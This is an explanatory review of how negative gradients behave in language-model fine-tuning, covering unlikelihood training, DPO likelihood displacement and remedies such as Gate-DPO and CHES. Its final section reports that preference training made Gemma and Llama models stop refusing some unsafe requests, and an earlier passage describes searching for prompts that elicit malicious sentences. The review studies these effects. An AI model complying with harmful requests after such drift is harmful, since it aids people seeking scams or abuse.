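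The first stage trained on twice as many responses, which could have improved the answers by itself, so the experiment does not prove that less squeezing improved them. A fairer baseline would have trained on a second set of acceptable answers in place of the rejected ones.

Ren warns that the method could be unsafe if the rejected responses contain harmful material, because DPO might not fully reverse what the model learned from them. Ren suggests training on a varied set of acceptable answers instead, or removing the sensitive parts first.

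### Updates that share a context, and updates that do not

The proof covers one negative update in one context (the prompt plus the tokens generated so far). Preference training combines negative updates with positive ones, which can remove the squeezing effect entirely.

In the four-output example, suppose one step lowers D and raises C by the same amount. The two gradients cancel exactly on the logits of A and B, so only the logits of C and D change. C's probability rises from 0.099 to 0.23, while the probability of A, the top output, falls from 0.60 to 0.51, which is the reverse of squeezing.

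Ren points out that this cancellation rarely lasts for a whole response. If the chosen response begins "I think" and the rejected one "I don't believe", the model predicts only the first two words of each from the same context. After that the contexts differ, so a negative update in one no longer has a matching positive update.

Whether an update spreads to another context depends on how similarly the model represents the two contexts internally. In the simplified classifier, each logit's change in the second context equals its change in the first multiplied by a similarity score. With a score of 0.5, a step against D raises A's logit by 0.30 and B's by 0.15 in the second context.

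It does so even if A is not the top output there. If the second context favours C, whose logit rises by only about 0.05, the step can move probability away from C and make the predictions less concentrated. A negative update therefore squeezes other contexts only when they tend to favour the same tokens. The proof covers a single context, so we can't tell from it how often that happens in a language model.

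Ren and Sutherland assume that the relative similarities between examples stay fairly stable during training. They checked this directly in a small network that recognises digits, where the similarity rankings settled after the early stages. The full calculation took too much computation for language models, so they tracked a lower bound on the similarity instead, and that bound also remained fairly stable.

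Ren uses the spread between contexts to explain why chosen responses can become less likely. In each pass through the data, a chosen response receives one strong positive update, along with weak effects from the negative updates on every other example. With thousands of examples, the weak effects could add up to more than the strong one. Much of this explanation depends on Ren's assumption that the other examples' positive updates are too local to matter if the dataset is varied enough.

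A toy experiment provides some support for it. Ren trained a model with a vocabulary of 16 tokens to predict each token in random sequences from the one before it. Positive updates alone made the model's predictions more even, but adding equally strong negative updates on other random sequences made them more concentrated. The thesis summarises this as "Positive gradients scatter, negative gradients unite", since positive updates raise the probabilities of many different tokens, while negative updates with different targets often raise the probabilities of the same likely ones.

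The experiment shows that positive and negative updates do not have to cancel over a sequence. But it probably exaggerates the contrast between them, because random sequences contain no pattern for positive updates to reinforce. Real answers to similar questions often share words and facts, so their positive updates can reinforce one another too.

### Negative updates over a whole training run

Negative updates can also be useful, as Ren and Sutherland accept. They note that developers typically run DPO at a lower learning rate than supervised fine-tuning, which limits squeezing. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) go further in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, arguing that an effect found in a single step may not persist through training.

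They first collected the finished model's answers to questions held out from training. Then they went back to earlier checkpoints and calculated whether the positive and negative parts of each update would have made those final answers more likely. The score for each part is

gradient of the loss on the final answers · gradient of that part of the training loss

where the dot means multiplying the two gradients entry by entry and adding up the results. A positive score means that this part moves the model towards its final answers. The scores correlated almost perfectly with the actual effect of taking a single step.

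The final answers consist of the model's top-ranked token at each position, so if squeezing steadily reinforced those tokens, the negative part should have a positive score. The results varied with the training method.

| Training | Effect of the negative part |
|---|---|
| Negative updates only (unlearning) | Towards the final answers throughout |
| DPO, questions like the training data | No clear push towards the final answers |
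| DPO, questions from another dataset | Away at first, towards them later |
| PPO and GRPO (reinforcement learning) | Mostly away from the final answers |

The unlearning result is weaker evidence than it seems. When a model receives only negative updates, all of its change comes from them, so they are almost guaranteed to move it somewhat towards its final answers. The finding that they pushed it in that direction throughout training is more informative.

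The DPO results are harder to reconcile with squeezing as a constant effect. On questions like those in the training data, the positive part accounted for most of the model's movement towards its final answers. On questions from another dataset, the positive part moved the model towards its final answers early in training, and the negative part did so later. Wang and colleagues then removed the part that was moving the model away from those answers, either the negative part early on or the positive part later. Both changes lowered the model's win rate, so a part that opposed the final answers could still improve them.

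The reinforcement-learning results fit the four-output example better than they first appear to. PPO and GRPO are on-policy, meaning they train on outputs sampled from the model itself, so they mostly lower the probability of fairly likely outputs. This spreads probability among the alternatives. Wang and colleagues interpret the negative updates as helping the model keep exploring different answers.

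In *SPS*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion, blaming squeezing for the narrow range of answers that models often produce after reinforcement learning. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math 7B with GRPO, the share of AIME 2025 problems it solved at least once in 128 attempts did not rise steadily. Squeezing could cause this, but so could positive updates that repeatedly reinforce the same few successful answers.

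Their remedy alternates reinforcement learning with training the model to imitate its own samples, especially the less likely ones. On BRUMO, another mathematics benchmark, it raised the share of problems that Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B solved within 128 attempts by 10 points, to 63.3%. Imitating unlikely samples should widen the range of answers regardless of what narrowed it, so the improvement does not show that squeezing was the cause.

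Based on their findings, Wang and colleagues varied the strength of negative updates during training. Their version of DPO gradually shifts weight from the positive part to the negative part, while their versions of PPO and GRPO weaken or strengthen the negative part on different schedules. Averaged over three runs each, these versions scored higher than the standard methods on every task and model tested. But the schedules scale all negative updates together, so it is unclear from these gains whether updates against very unlikely outputs helped or hurt.

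## Does unlikelihood training avoid the problem?

Unlikelihood training mostly avoids outsized updates from very unlikely tokens, because its penalty shrinks as a token's probability falls. Its side effects come mainly from tokens to which the model assigns high probability. The shrinking penalty also makes it slow to suppress an output that is already unlikely.

### Repetitive text

*Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method to make generated text less dull and repetitive. Language models of the time often got stuck in loops when they always chose the most probable next token. One model, asked to continue a sentence about the languages in a song, wrote "Portuguese" dozens of times in a row.

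At each position in the training text, the method penalises every token that has already appeared, except the correct next token. Welleck and colleagues call these tokens negative candidates, and nobody has to label them. Common words appear early in almost any text, so the penalty also discourages the model from overusing them.

### A penalty that fades

For a penalised token with probability p, the unlikelihood loss is

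loss = −log(1 − p)

The slope of this loss with respect to p is 1/(1 − p). Multiplying it by the softmax slopes, p(1 − p) for the token's own logit and −p × pⱼ for the logit of another token j, gives

gradient on the penalised token's logit = p

gradient on token j's logit = −p × pⱼ/(1 − p)

A training step lowers the penalised token's logit and raises all the others. The other tokens' probabilities add up to 1 − p, so the upward pushes add up to p, the same size as the downward push.

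A step that directly lowers log p pushes the token's logit down by 1 − p and raises each other token's logit by that token's probability, pⱼ. The unlikelihood step is therefore this step multiplied by p/(1 − p), the token's odds. The table compares how far each step pushes the token's logit down.

| Probability (p) | Lowering log p | Unlikelihood loss | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
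| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0101 |
| 0.0001 | 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

In the earlier four-output example, ten full-size steps that lowered log p for output D cut its probability from 0.001 to about 10⁻¹¹. Ten unlikelihood steps would cut it only to about 0.000985. They would still move some probability to the top output, as in the squeezing effect, but that output would rise only from 0.600 to about 0.601.

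The fading matters because there are many negative candidates. Suppose 500 different tokens have already appeared, and each has a probability of 0.0001 at the next position. Lowering log p for all of them would push each logit down by nearly 1, while the correct token's loss pushes its logit up by at most 1. With the unlikelihood loss, the 500 downward pushes total about 0.05.

The drawback of unlikelihood training is slow progress at low probabilities. For example, suppose a model has two possible outputs, and its logits move by 0.1 times the gradient at each step. Reducing an output's probability p from 0.01 to 0.001 takes about 12 steps when training lowers log p, and about 4,500 with the unlikelihood loss. Reducing it further to 0.0001 takes about 12 more steps when training lowers log p, and about 45,000 more with the unlikelihood loss.

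### When other wrong tokens rise

Adding the penalty to the ordinary loss with a weight α gives

loss = −log p(correct token) − α × log(1 − p(penalised token))

For any other incorrect token j, the ordinary loss lowers the logit by pⱼ, and the penalty raises it by α × pⱼ × p/(1 − p), where p is again the penalised token's probability. The total push is

−pⱼ × [1 − α × p/(1 − p)]

The logits of other incorrect tokens rise when the penalised token's probability p is greater than 1/(1 + α), which is one half when α = 1.

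Suppose the correct token has a probability of 0.1, the penalised token has 0.8, and one other incorrect token has 0.1. The table shows the pushes on their logits.

| Loss | Correct | Penalised | Other incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | +0.9 | −0.8 | −0.1 |
| Penalty | +0.4 | −0.8 | +0.4 |
| Both, with α = 1 | +1.3 | −1.6 | +0.3 |

The threshold applies to logits, and a token's probability can rise even when its logit does not. If the logits move by 0.1 times these amounts, the other incorrect token's probability rises from 0.100 to 0.105 with the ordinary loss alone, and to 0.115 with both losses. The correct token's probability rises to 0.116 with the ordinary loss alone, and to 0.127 with both.

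Lin, Han and Joty (2021), in *Straight to the Gradient*, derive the same threshold but argue that above it, training lowers the probability of the correct token, because doing so would make the gradient smaller. But training minimises the loss, not the size of the gradient, and the gradient still pushes the correct token's logit up. In the example above, the penalty strengthens that push from 0.9 to 1.3.

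*A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) points out that several negative candidates can also interfere with one another. The penalty on each candidate raises the logits of all the others. With α = 1, a candidate's logit rises overall if the odds of the other candidates total more than 2. One other candidate with a probability above two-thirds is enough, so a strong penalty on one repeated word can promote another repeated word.

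Even without these interactions, the penalty biases the model against legitimate repetition. In the Wikipedia articles that Welleck and colleagues used, 49% of words had appeared in the preceding 128 words. Suppose that in some context the correct next word is an earlier word half the time and a new word the other half. Ordinary training would give the earlier word a probability of one-half, but unlikelihood training with α = 1 would give it one-third.

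### Penalising whole responses

Some unwanted outputs are whole responses, such as a reply that contradicts what the speaker said earlier. Applying the loss to the probability of the whole response would give almost no signal, because that probability is so small. In the earlier example of a 100-token response whose tokens each have probability 0.9, the loss would multiply the gradient of the response's log-likelihood by only about 0.00003. Applying the loss to each token separately multiplies the gradient of each token's log-likelihood by 9, which is about 340,000 times as much.

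*Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training* (Li, Roller and colleagues, 2019) penalises each token of a contradictory reply, but the loss pushes hardest against the most predictable words. If the word that creates the contradiction has a probability of 0.05 and an ordinary word beside it has 0.95, the ordinary word is pushed down 19 times as hard.

The token-level loss works better when the unwanted tokens are likely ones. When Li and colleagues penalised repeated phrases in a model's long answers to questions, the share of repeated phrases fell from 61.7% to 5.5%, while perplexity rose only from 21.0 to 21.4. Perplexity rose noticeably only when the penalty had a very large weight.

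### How well it reduced repetition

Welleck and colleagues trained a 16-layer model on more than 100 million words of Wikipedia. They also developed a sequence-level version of the penalty, in which the model writes a continuation and is penalised for the tokens in any phrase it repeats. Training with this version took only 1,500 updates.

The table shows the share of four-word phrases that are duplicates in 100-word continuations. Greedy search always picks the most probable next word, while beam search compares several partial continuations and keeps the most probable ones.

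| Training | Repetition, greedy search | Repetition, beam search | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.2% | 52.3% | 25.64 |
| Token-level penalty | 28.3% | 33.6% | 26.91 |
| Sequence-level penalty | 13.7% | 1.9% | 25.42 |
| Both | 5.8% | 1.3% | 26.72 |

Human text had a repetition rate of 0.6%. Crowdworkers preferred the model trained with both penalties to the ordinary model in 82% of comparisons, but preferred human text to the penalized model in 64%.

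The sequence-level penalty suits the unlikelihood loss because greedy search selects the most probable token at each step, and the loss penalises probable tokens relatively strongly. Part of the penalty's benefit may come from making the model less confident. When Welleck and colleagues penalised a random 10% of the generated tokens, repetition on their validation data still fell from 42.9% to 25.3%. Penalising repeated phrases instead reduced it to 13.0%.

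Perplexity results were less favourable in other experiments. Welleck and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 with the penalty and reduced its repetition rate from 50.6% to 4.2%. They describe the model's quality as unchanged, since its perplexity fell from 20.75 to 18.49, but ordinary fine-tuning on the same text reduced it further, to 15.82. Lin and colleagues also found higher perplexity with the token-level penalty (16.1) than with ordinary training (13.2).

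A higher learning rate could make the text ungrammatical. Jiang and colleagues had to train with the sequence-level penalty at one-tenth the learning rate they used for other methods, because at the higher rate the model often repeated a single token many times in a row. They found that, for later words, the model's choice had become only slightly more probable than the alternatives. Lowering the probability of likely tokens and raising that of all the others could have this effect.

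### Later versions

Jiang and colleagues proposed a loss that compares only the correct token with the penalised ones and leaves all other logits unchanged:

loss = log(1 + Σ exp(penalised token's logit − correct token's logit))

Combined with the ordinary loss, the new loss reduced the share of repeated four-token phrases in GPT-2's text from 50.9% to 0.8%, compared with 14.4% for the two unlikelihood penalties together. Perplexity was similar on long passages, at 18.7 and 18.9, but on 50-token passages it was 64.0 with the new loss and 27.4 with the unlikelihood penalties.

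Yang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-level Adaptive Contrastive Learning for Knowledge Internalization in Dialogue Generation*, instead made the unlikelihood penalty fade faster. They wanted to stop dialogue models from copying long passages out of a reference text. Their method penalises only the most probable token from that text and multiplies the penalty by

1 − cos(πp)

This factor is 1 when p is 0.5 and about 0.0005 when p is 0.01. With the paper's setting of α = 4, the factor also raises the threshold at which other incorrect tokens start to gain, from 0.20 to 0.33. Removing the factor increased perplexity from 20.9 to 23.7 and the share of heavily copied replies from 7.9% to 12.1%. A penalty that shrinks as a token becomes less likely can therefore help even when training targets likely tokens.

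*Implicit Unlikelihood Training* (Lagutin, Gavrilov and Kalaidin, 2021) adds reinforcement learning to the sequence-level penalty. The method scores each continuation by how little it repeats itself, then raises the log-likelihood of continuations that score above the batch average and lowers that of the rest. With greedy search, a small GPT-2 model's repetition rate was 5.6% after unlikelihood training and 0.5% with the best version of the new method, while perplexity was about 19.5 for both. The advantage almost disappeared when the model sampled from a wide range of tokens, with a repetition rate of 0.6% for both methods.

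### Lowering the log-likelihood directly

He and Glass (2019) used the stronger alternative, which lowers the log-likelihood of whole responses, in *Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation*. They searched for prompts that made a dialogue model give a high probability to any of 500 malicious sentences. Each time they found such a prompt, they lowered the log-likelihood of the malicious sentence and took an ordinary training step on a normal reply.

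For a model trained on technical-support chats, the search succeeded for 16.4% of the sentences before this training and for none afterwards. For similar sentences that the training had not used, the rate fell from 12.6% to 2.0%. Perplexity rose only from 59.5 to 60.4.

The stopping rule probably helped limit the damage. A prompt counted as a success only if every word in the malicious sentence had a probability above about 0.017, the model's typical word probability on test data, and training on a prompt stopped once it no longer met this condition. At a probability of 0.017, lowering log p still pushes a word's logit down by 0.983, whereas an unlikelihood step would push it down by only 0.017.

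Negative training still caused side effects. Words such as "you" and "are" appeared in many of the malicious sentences, and repeated penalties sometimes made them improbable in ordinary text. Tianxing He and James Glass exempted the most common words from the penalty to prevent this.

They also used the method against stock replies such as "I don't know". In a model trained on telephone conversations, the most common reply's share of answers fell from 37.4% to 9.8%. But the penalty also applied to the marker that ends each reply, so the model began to write long, ungrammatical replies. Reducing the marker's penalty to one-tenth helped, while removing it made replies extremely short. The unlikelihood loss might not have prevented the long replies, because the marker is often likely at the end of a reply.

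Neither He and Glass nor Welleck and colleagues compared the two losses on the same model and data. The argument that it is safer to use a penalty that fades as tokens become very unlikely therefore rests mainly on the gradients. Some unlearning methods similarly give unlikely tokens less weight in gradient ascent.

### Confident mistakes in mathematics

Researchers still use the unlikelihood loss. In *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained models on 50,000 correct solutions to which the models gave relatively low probability. In one version, they also penalised the tokens of 50,000 wrong solutions to which the models gave high probability. They aimed to move probability from confident mistakes to other lines of reasoning before reinforcement learning.

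They gave the penalty a weight of only 0.0001, arguing that a larger weight would make the gradient explode. However, the gradient on the logits stays bounded even as the penalised token's probability, p, approaches 1. The upward push on each other token's logit is that token's probability multiplied by p/(1 − p). When p is 0.99, this factor is 99, but the other tokens' probabilities add up to only 0.01, so the upward pushes add up to 0.99.

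A small weight α may also be necessary because most tokens in a wrong solution are ordinary words and correct intermediate steps, which also occur in correct solutions. If training rewards and penalises a token equally often in similar contexts, the combined loss is lowest when the token's probability is 1/(1 + α). That is 0.5 when α is 1 and 0.9999 when α is 0.0001, so a large weight would lower the model's confidence in text it should predict easily.

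The table shows the percentage of answers that were correct, averaged over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Stage | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | After fine-tuning | 26.2 | 25.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | After reinforcement learning | 28.4 | 29.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | After fine-tuning | 38.8 | 37.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | After reinforcement learning | 41.3 | 41.3 |

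The penalty kept the 7B model's predictions more varied early in reinforcement learning, but its effect on accuracy was small and inconsistent. Most of the improvement came from choosing which correct solutions to train on. The 1.5B model averaged 20.2 after fine-tuning on randomly chosen solutions and 26.2 after fine-tuning on less likely ones, although selecting less likely solutions also favoured longer ones.

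The 1.5B model did worse with larger weights. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 after fine-tuning was 35.4% with a weight of 0.0001, 26.7% with 0.0003 and 30.2% with 0.0005. The partial recovery at the largest weight suggests that some of the difference is noise.

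## Why can preference training make the preferred answer less likely?

Preference training can make the preferred answer less likely because its objective depends only on how likely that answer is relative to the rejected one. The objective can therefore improve while both answers become less likely, as long as the rejected answer falls further. Large updates against very unlikely rejected answers contribute to the preferred answer's fall. Similarity between the two answers can also cause it, even when neither answer is unusual for the model.

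### The loss and its gradient

For each pair of responses, direct preference optimisation (DPO) measures how far the chosen response has pulled ahead of the rejected one since training began:

lead = log(p₊/r₊) − log(p₋/r₋)

Here p₊ and p₋ are the model's current probabilities for the chosen and rejected responses, and r₊ and r₋ are their probabilities under the reference model. The loss is

loss = −log σ(β × lead)

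where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) and β is a constant, often 0.1. Its gradient is

−w × (∇ log p₊ − ∇ log p₋), with w = β × σ(−β × lead)

A training step pushes log p₊ up and log p₋ down with the same weight, w. With β = 0.1, the weight is 0.05 when the lead is 0, 0.027 when it is 10 and 0.0007 when it is 50.

The weight does not depend on how unlikely the rejected response already is. Suppose two rejected responses have the same length, and the reference model assigns them log-likelihoods of −60 and −300. Both pairs start with a lead of 0, so both start with a weight of 0.05, even though the second response is already extremely unlikely.

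The weight also fades slowly, dropping to a tenth of its starting value only when the lead reaches about 29. If the chosen response's probability stays the same, a rejected response of 100 tokens reaches that point when each token has lost about a quarter of its probability. If both responses' log-probabilities fall by 29, the lead is still 0 and the weight has not changed. A rare rejected response can therefore keep receiving large negative updates.

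### When both responses fall

Suppose the preferred answer's log-likelihood falls from −100 to −110 during training, and the rejected answer's falls from −100 to −130. The preferred answer now leads by 20, which lowers the loss, but the model is less likely to give it than before. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They describe it as benign if the lost probability goes to equally good answers, such as paraphrases, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

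Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, derive a condition for it. Let g₊ and g₋ be the gradients of log p₊ and log p₋. For a small step on one pair,

change in log p₊ ∝ |g₊|² − g₊ · g₋

change in log p₋ ∝ g₊ · g₋ − |g₋|²

Each response's change depends on the other's gradient, which they call gradient entanglement. The chosen response becomes less likely when g₊ · g₋ is greater than |g₊|². This is the same as

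cosine of the angle between g₊ and g₋ > |g₊| / |g₋|

Suppose g₊ has a norm of 1, g₋ has a norm of 2 and the cosine is 0.6. Then g₊ · g₋ is 1.2, so the chosen response changes by −0.2 units and the rejected one by −2.8. If g₋ had a norm of 1.5 instead, g₊ · g₋ would be 0.9 and the chosen response would gain 0.1.

The cosine between two gradients cannot exceed 1, so training on a single pair can lower the probability of its own chosen response only if the rejected response has the larger gradient. The two gradients must also point in similar directions. The rejected response can have a larger gradient because its tokens are less likely or because it is longer. A token with a probability of 0.5, for example, has a logit gradient about five times as large as a token with a probability of 0.9. The gradients can point in similar directions because the responses are similar.

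Training tends to widen the difference between the two gradients, shrinking the chosen response's and enlarging the rejected one's. Yuan and colleagues found that the rejected response often had the larger gradient. Sometimes the chosen response's gradient is larger, and both responses then become more likely. On the same set of preferences about summaries, the probabilities of both responses fell in Llama 3 8B but tended to rise in Mistral 7B.

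### Very unlikely rejected responses

*3D-Properties* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2024) argues most directly that rarity is the cause. It names three properties of DPO: the likelihood of rejected responses drops drastically, training degrades into merely suppressing them, and probability disperses to responses outside the training data.

The derivation takes the slope of the loss with respect to each response's probability. As the rejected response's probability, p₋, approaches zero, the slope for that response grows without limit, in proportion to p₋^(β − 1), while the slope for the chosen response shrinks to zero, in proportion to p₋^β. With β = 0.1, dividing p₋ by 100 makes the first slope 63 times as large and the second 37% smaller.

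These slopes exaggerate the imbalance because training adjusts parameters rather than probabilities. The steep slope for the rejected response comes from the inverse-probability factor, which the softmax cancels. In an appendix, Yan and colleagues extend the calculation to the logits and find that the gradients for the two responses have the same scale. Dividing p₋ by 100 reduces both gradients by 37%. The only remaining imbalance comes from the softmax factor 1 − p.

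The same problem affects their comparison with reward models, which are separate models that score answers. They argue that reward models avoid the three properties because the reward model's loss has equal and opposite slopes for the two scores, but DPO's loss also has equal and opposite slopes for the two log-likelihoods. A more relevant difference is that a reward model can lower one answer's score without raising another's, whereas a language model that lowers one answer's probability must raise the probability of others, because the probabilities sum to one.

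The experiments support the theory better than the derivation does. In a small network with 4 prompts and 10 possible responses, the chosen responses gained probability at first and lost it later. The lost probability went to two responses that appeared in none of the training pairs. The effect was mild in the case representing on-policy data, where the chosen and rejected responses both started with a probability of 0.12 and the best response peaked at about 0.6. The network trained on the same few pairs for hundreds of passes, so the results exaggerate what would happen in an ordinary DPO run.

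They also trained two Baichuan2 language models on mathematics problems. The on-policy responses came from the 33-billion-parameter model, and GPT-4 picked the best and worst of eight attempts. The off-policy chosen responses were the dataset's solutions, and the rejected ones came from a weaker model, Qwen1.5 7B. The table shows the percentage of test answers that GPT-4 gave full marks.

| Chosen response | Rejected response | 13B model | 33B model |
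|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Before training | 32.2 | 44.5 |
| On-policy | On-policy | 37.1 | 47.5 |
| Off-policy | On-policy | 32.9 | 44.2 |
| On-policy | Off-policy | 28.3 | 44.5 |
| Off-policy | Off-policy | 26.8 | 46.6 |

Training the 13B model on off-policy rejected responses lowered its score below the starting point, as the rarity explanation predicts. The 33B model did not show this pattern and did almost as well with fully off-policy pairs as with fully on-policy ones. The 13B result is clearer, but it is a less direct test because the 13B model trained on the 33B model's responses rather than its own. Yan and colleagues treat the two models' outputs as approximately interchangeable because the models had similar training data.

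### Weakening updates against unlikely responses

If pushing down very unlikely responses does the damage, weakening only those pushes should prevent it. *Gradient-Gated DPO* tests this with a method called Gate-DPO, which multiplies the rejected part of the lead by a number between 0 and 1:

gated lead = log(p₊/r₊) − g × log(p₋/r₋)

g = σ(50 × (s − τ))

In the sequence-level version, s is the geometric mean of the rejected response's token probabilities, and the threshold τ is 0.10. The gate g is 0.99 when s is 0.2, 0.5 when s is 0.1 and 0.08 when s is 0.05. A token-level version sets s to the 10th percentile of the token probabilities and τ to 0.005, so a few very unlikely tokens can lower the gate. Despite its name, this version also applies one gate to the whole response. Both versions treat g as a constant when computing the gradient.

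The main experiment used Pythia-410M and Anthropic-HH, a public set of preferences about helpful and harmless answers. The table shows average changes in log-likelihood compared with the model before DPO, and the change in the gap between chosen and rejected responses. The table also includes Cal-DPO, a rival method that adds a target for each response. With β = 0.1, Cal-DPO pulls log(p₊/r₊) towards 5 and log(p₋/r₋) towards −5.

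| Method | Gap | Chosen responses | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| Gate-DPO, sequence-level | 8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |
| Gate-DPO, token-level | 8.90 | +1.30 | −3.86 |
| Cal-DPO | 7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |

The sequence-level gate reversed the fall in the likelihood of chosen responses and prevented about 95% of the fall for unrelated ones. But the unrelated group includes shuffled and random words as well as real sentences, and a model can safely make nonsense less likely. The gate also produced a smaller gap between chosen and rejected responses than DPO did. This isn't necessarily a loss, because much of DPO's larger gap came from making rejected responses even less likely.

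The gate weakens negative updates and also keeps the lead small, so the weight w stays large for longer. Suppose the chosen response is as likely as before training, the rejected one has lost 40 log units and g is 0.1. Ordinary DPO would have a lead of 40 and a weight of 0.0018. With the gate, the lead is 4 and the weight is 0.040, so the push on the chosen response is 22 times as strong. The push against the rejected response, after multiplying by g, is still about twice as strong as under ordinary DPO. At the start of training, when both leads are 0, the same gate would cut the push against the rejected response to a tenth of its strength under ordinary DPO.

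The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of sparing unlikely responses from the benefit of continuing to train on chosen ones. Cal-DPO makes the rarity explanation harder to establish, because its results were close to the gate's even though its targets depend on how far each response's probability has moved from its value under the reference model, not on how unlikely the response is.

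The token-level gate cannot fall below 0.44, however unlikely the rejected tokens become, because s cannot fall below 0. The sequence-level gate can fall to 0.007. The token-level version still worked about as well for chosen responses, which suggests that nearly eliminating the negative updates is unnecessary.

Chosen responses gained probability under Gate-DPO in all eight combinations of four models and two datasets, but ordinary DPO had not caused a substantial loss in every combination. On Anthropic-HH, chosen responses lost 6.24 log units under ordinary DPO in Qwen1.5 7B and only 0.06 in LLaMA 7B. The size of DPO's effect also varied between experiments. Chosen responses changed by −11.90 in the main experiment, but by −4.84 in a separate test of different thresholds that used the same model, data and training budget.

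Evidence that the answers improved is weak. GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 preferred the gated models' answers 52.0% to 68.7% of the time across 32 comparisons, but all the comparisons used the same 30 prompts. The small models often produced repetitive text with or without the gate.

### Similar answers

The main rival explanation is that the chosen and rejected responses are too alike. Yuan and colleagues demonstrated this by training GPT-2 to label the sentiment of tweets. The correct response became more likely when the two responses were just "Positive" and "Negative", but less likely when both continued with the word "sentiment". A longer shared ending reduced its probability further.

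The preferred answer can become less likely when it shares words with the rejected one, because training pushes the probabilities of those words both up and down. Suppose "sentiment" has a probability of 0.99 after "Positive" in the chosen response and 0.90 after "Negative" in the rejected one. DPO pushes its logit up by 0.01w in the chosen response and down by 0.10w in the rejected one. If the model represents the two contexts almost identically, the larger downward push makes "sentiment" less likely even in the chosen response, although the word was likely in both contexts.

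The proof of this effect assumes that the shared words are at least as likely in the chosen response as in the rejected one. The wider theory fitted the experiment less well. Under the entanglement condition, the responses with shared endings should have become more likely, because g₊ · g₋ never exceeded |g₊|², but they did not. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the condition failed because it is a first-order approximation, which is accurate only for very small steps.

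Razin and colleagues used one-token answers, so the preferred and dispreferred answers had no text in common. They asked models whether they agreed with a statement, then used DPO to train each model on a single prompt. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred token's probability between any two points in training, averaged over several prompts.

| Model | Preferred over | Fall in preferred token | Opposing or noncommittal tokens that gained |
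|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | None |
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma 2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | None |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Yes, Yeah |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | None |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

The opposing tokens gained probability when the two training tokens had similar meanings. The model computes a token's logit as the dot product of the hidden state and a vector stored for that token. DPO moves the hidden state in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. If the tokens are similar, the subtraction cancels much of what their vectors share, and the remaining direction may have little to do with the preferred token's meaning.

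Suppose the vectors are (2, 0) for "Yes", (−2, 0) for "No" and (−3, 1) for "Never". Training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" moves the hidden state in the direction (1, −1). This changes the logits of "Yes", "No" and "Never" in proportion to +2, −2 and −4. "No" gains on "Never", as intended, but "Yes" gains on both. Training also adjusts the vectors themselves, which directly raises the logit of "No" and lowers that of "Never", so "No" loses probability only if the effect of the change in the hidden state is larger.

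Razin and colleagues prove that, in training on one prompt with one-token answers, the preferred token cannot become less likely if the hidden state stays fixed. This is because the positive and negative updates cancel on the logits of all tokens except the two answers. The squeezing effect described by Ren and Sutherland therefore cannot explain displacement by itself in this setting. It may still contribute in longer responses, where the updates no longer cancel.

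The switch from "No" to "Yes" was mostly temporary. In OLMo 1B, the probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.40 on average after five training steps. By step 25, most of the probability had moved to a lower-case "no" with a space in front, which has the intended meaning. The table measures each fall from the preferred token's highest probability during training, so a token could fall and still end above where it started. In Gemma 2B, the preferred tokens ended 0.71 and 0.84 above their starting probabilities. The experiments show that displacement can happen with a single pair of tokens, but they don't show that DPO usually leaves a model with the opposite preference.

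### Measuring similarity

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues propose the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. It adds up the model's hidden states at every position in the chosen response to give a vector H₊, and does the same for the rejected response to give H₋. The score is

CHES = H₊ · H₋ − |H₊|²

A higher score should mean a larger drop in the chosen response's probability. The formula resembles the entanglement condition but uses hidden states instead of gradients, and computing it takes only one pass through the data.

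They tested the score by training three models on groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback. The likelihood of the chosen responses fell more in groups with higher scores and rose in the groups with the lowest scores. Two simpler measures did not predict the drops: the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, and the similarity of the final hidden states.

But CHES also reflects length. If every hidden state were the same vector with a norm of 1, a pair with a chosen response of 100 tokens and a rejected one of 200 would score 10,000, and swapping the lengths would change the score to −20,000. The highest-scoring pairs did tend to have longer rejected responses. Longer responses can produce larger gradients, so part of the score's success may come from gradient size rather than similarity. A second version of the score, which divides by the lengths, would give 0 in both cases.

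The theory behind the CHES score also accounts for token rarity. In the exact formula, each product of two hidden states is multiplied by the dot product of the two tokens' logit gradients. This coefficient is close to zero if the model predicted either token with near certainty, and cannot exceed 2 in size however unlikely the tokens are. CHES replaces every coefficient with 1, so it measures the similarity of the hidden states but not the rarity of the tokens.

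### Training that made models refuse less

Displacement can reverse the intended effect of safety training. Razin and colleagues sampled two responses from Gemma 2B IT and Llama 3 8B Instruct to each of several hundred unsafe requests, such as a request to write an email promoting a pyramid scheme. They marked refusals as preferred over answers that complied, and had another model choose the better response when both refused or both complied. In more than 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals.

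After one pass of DPO, Llama's refusal rate on the training requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusals fell by similar amounts on requests held out from training. The models now complied with some requests that had originally produced two refusals.

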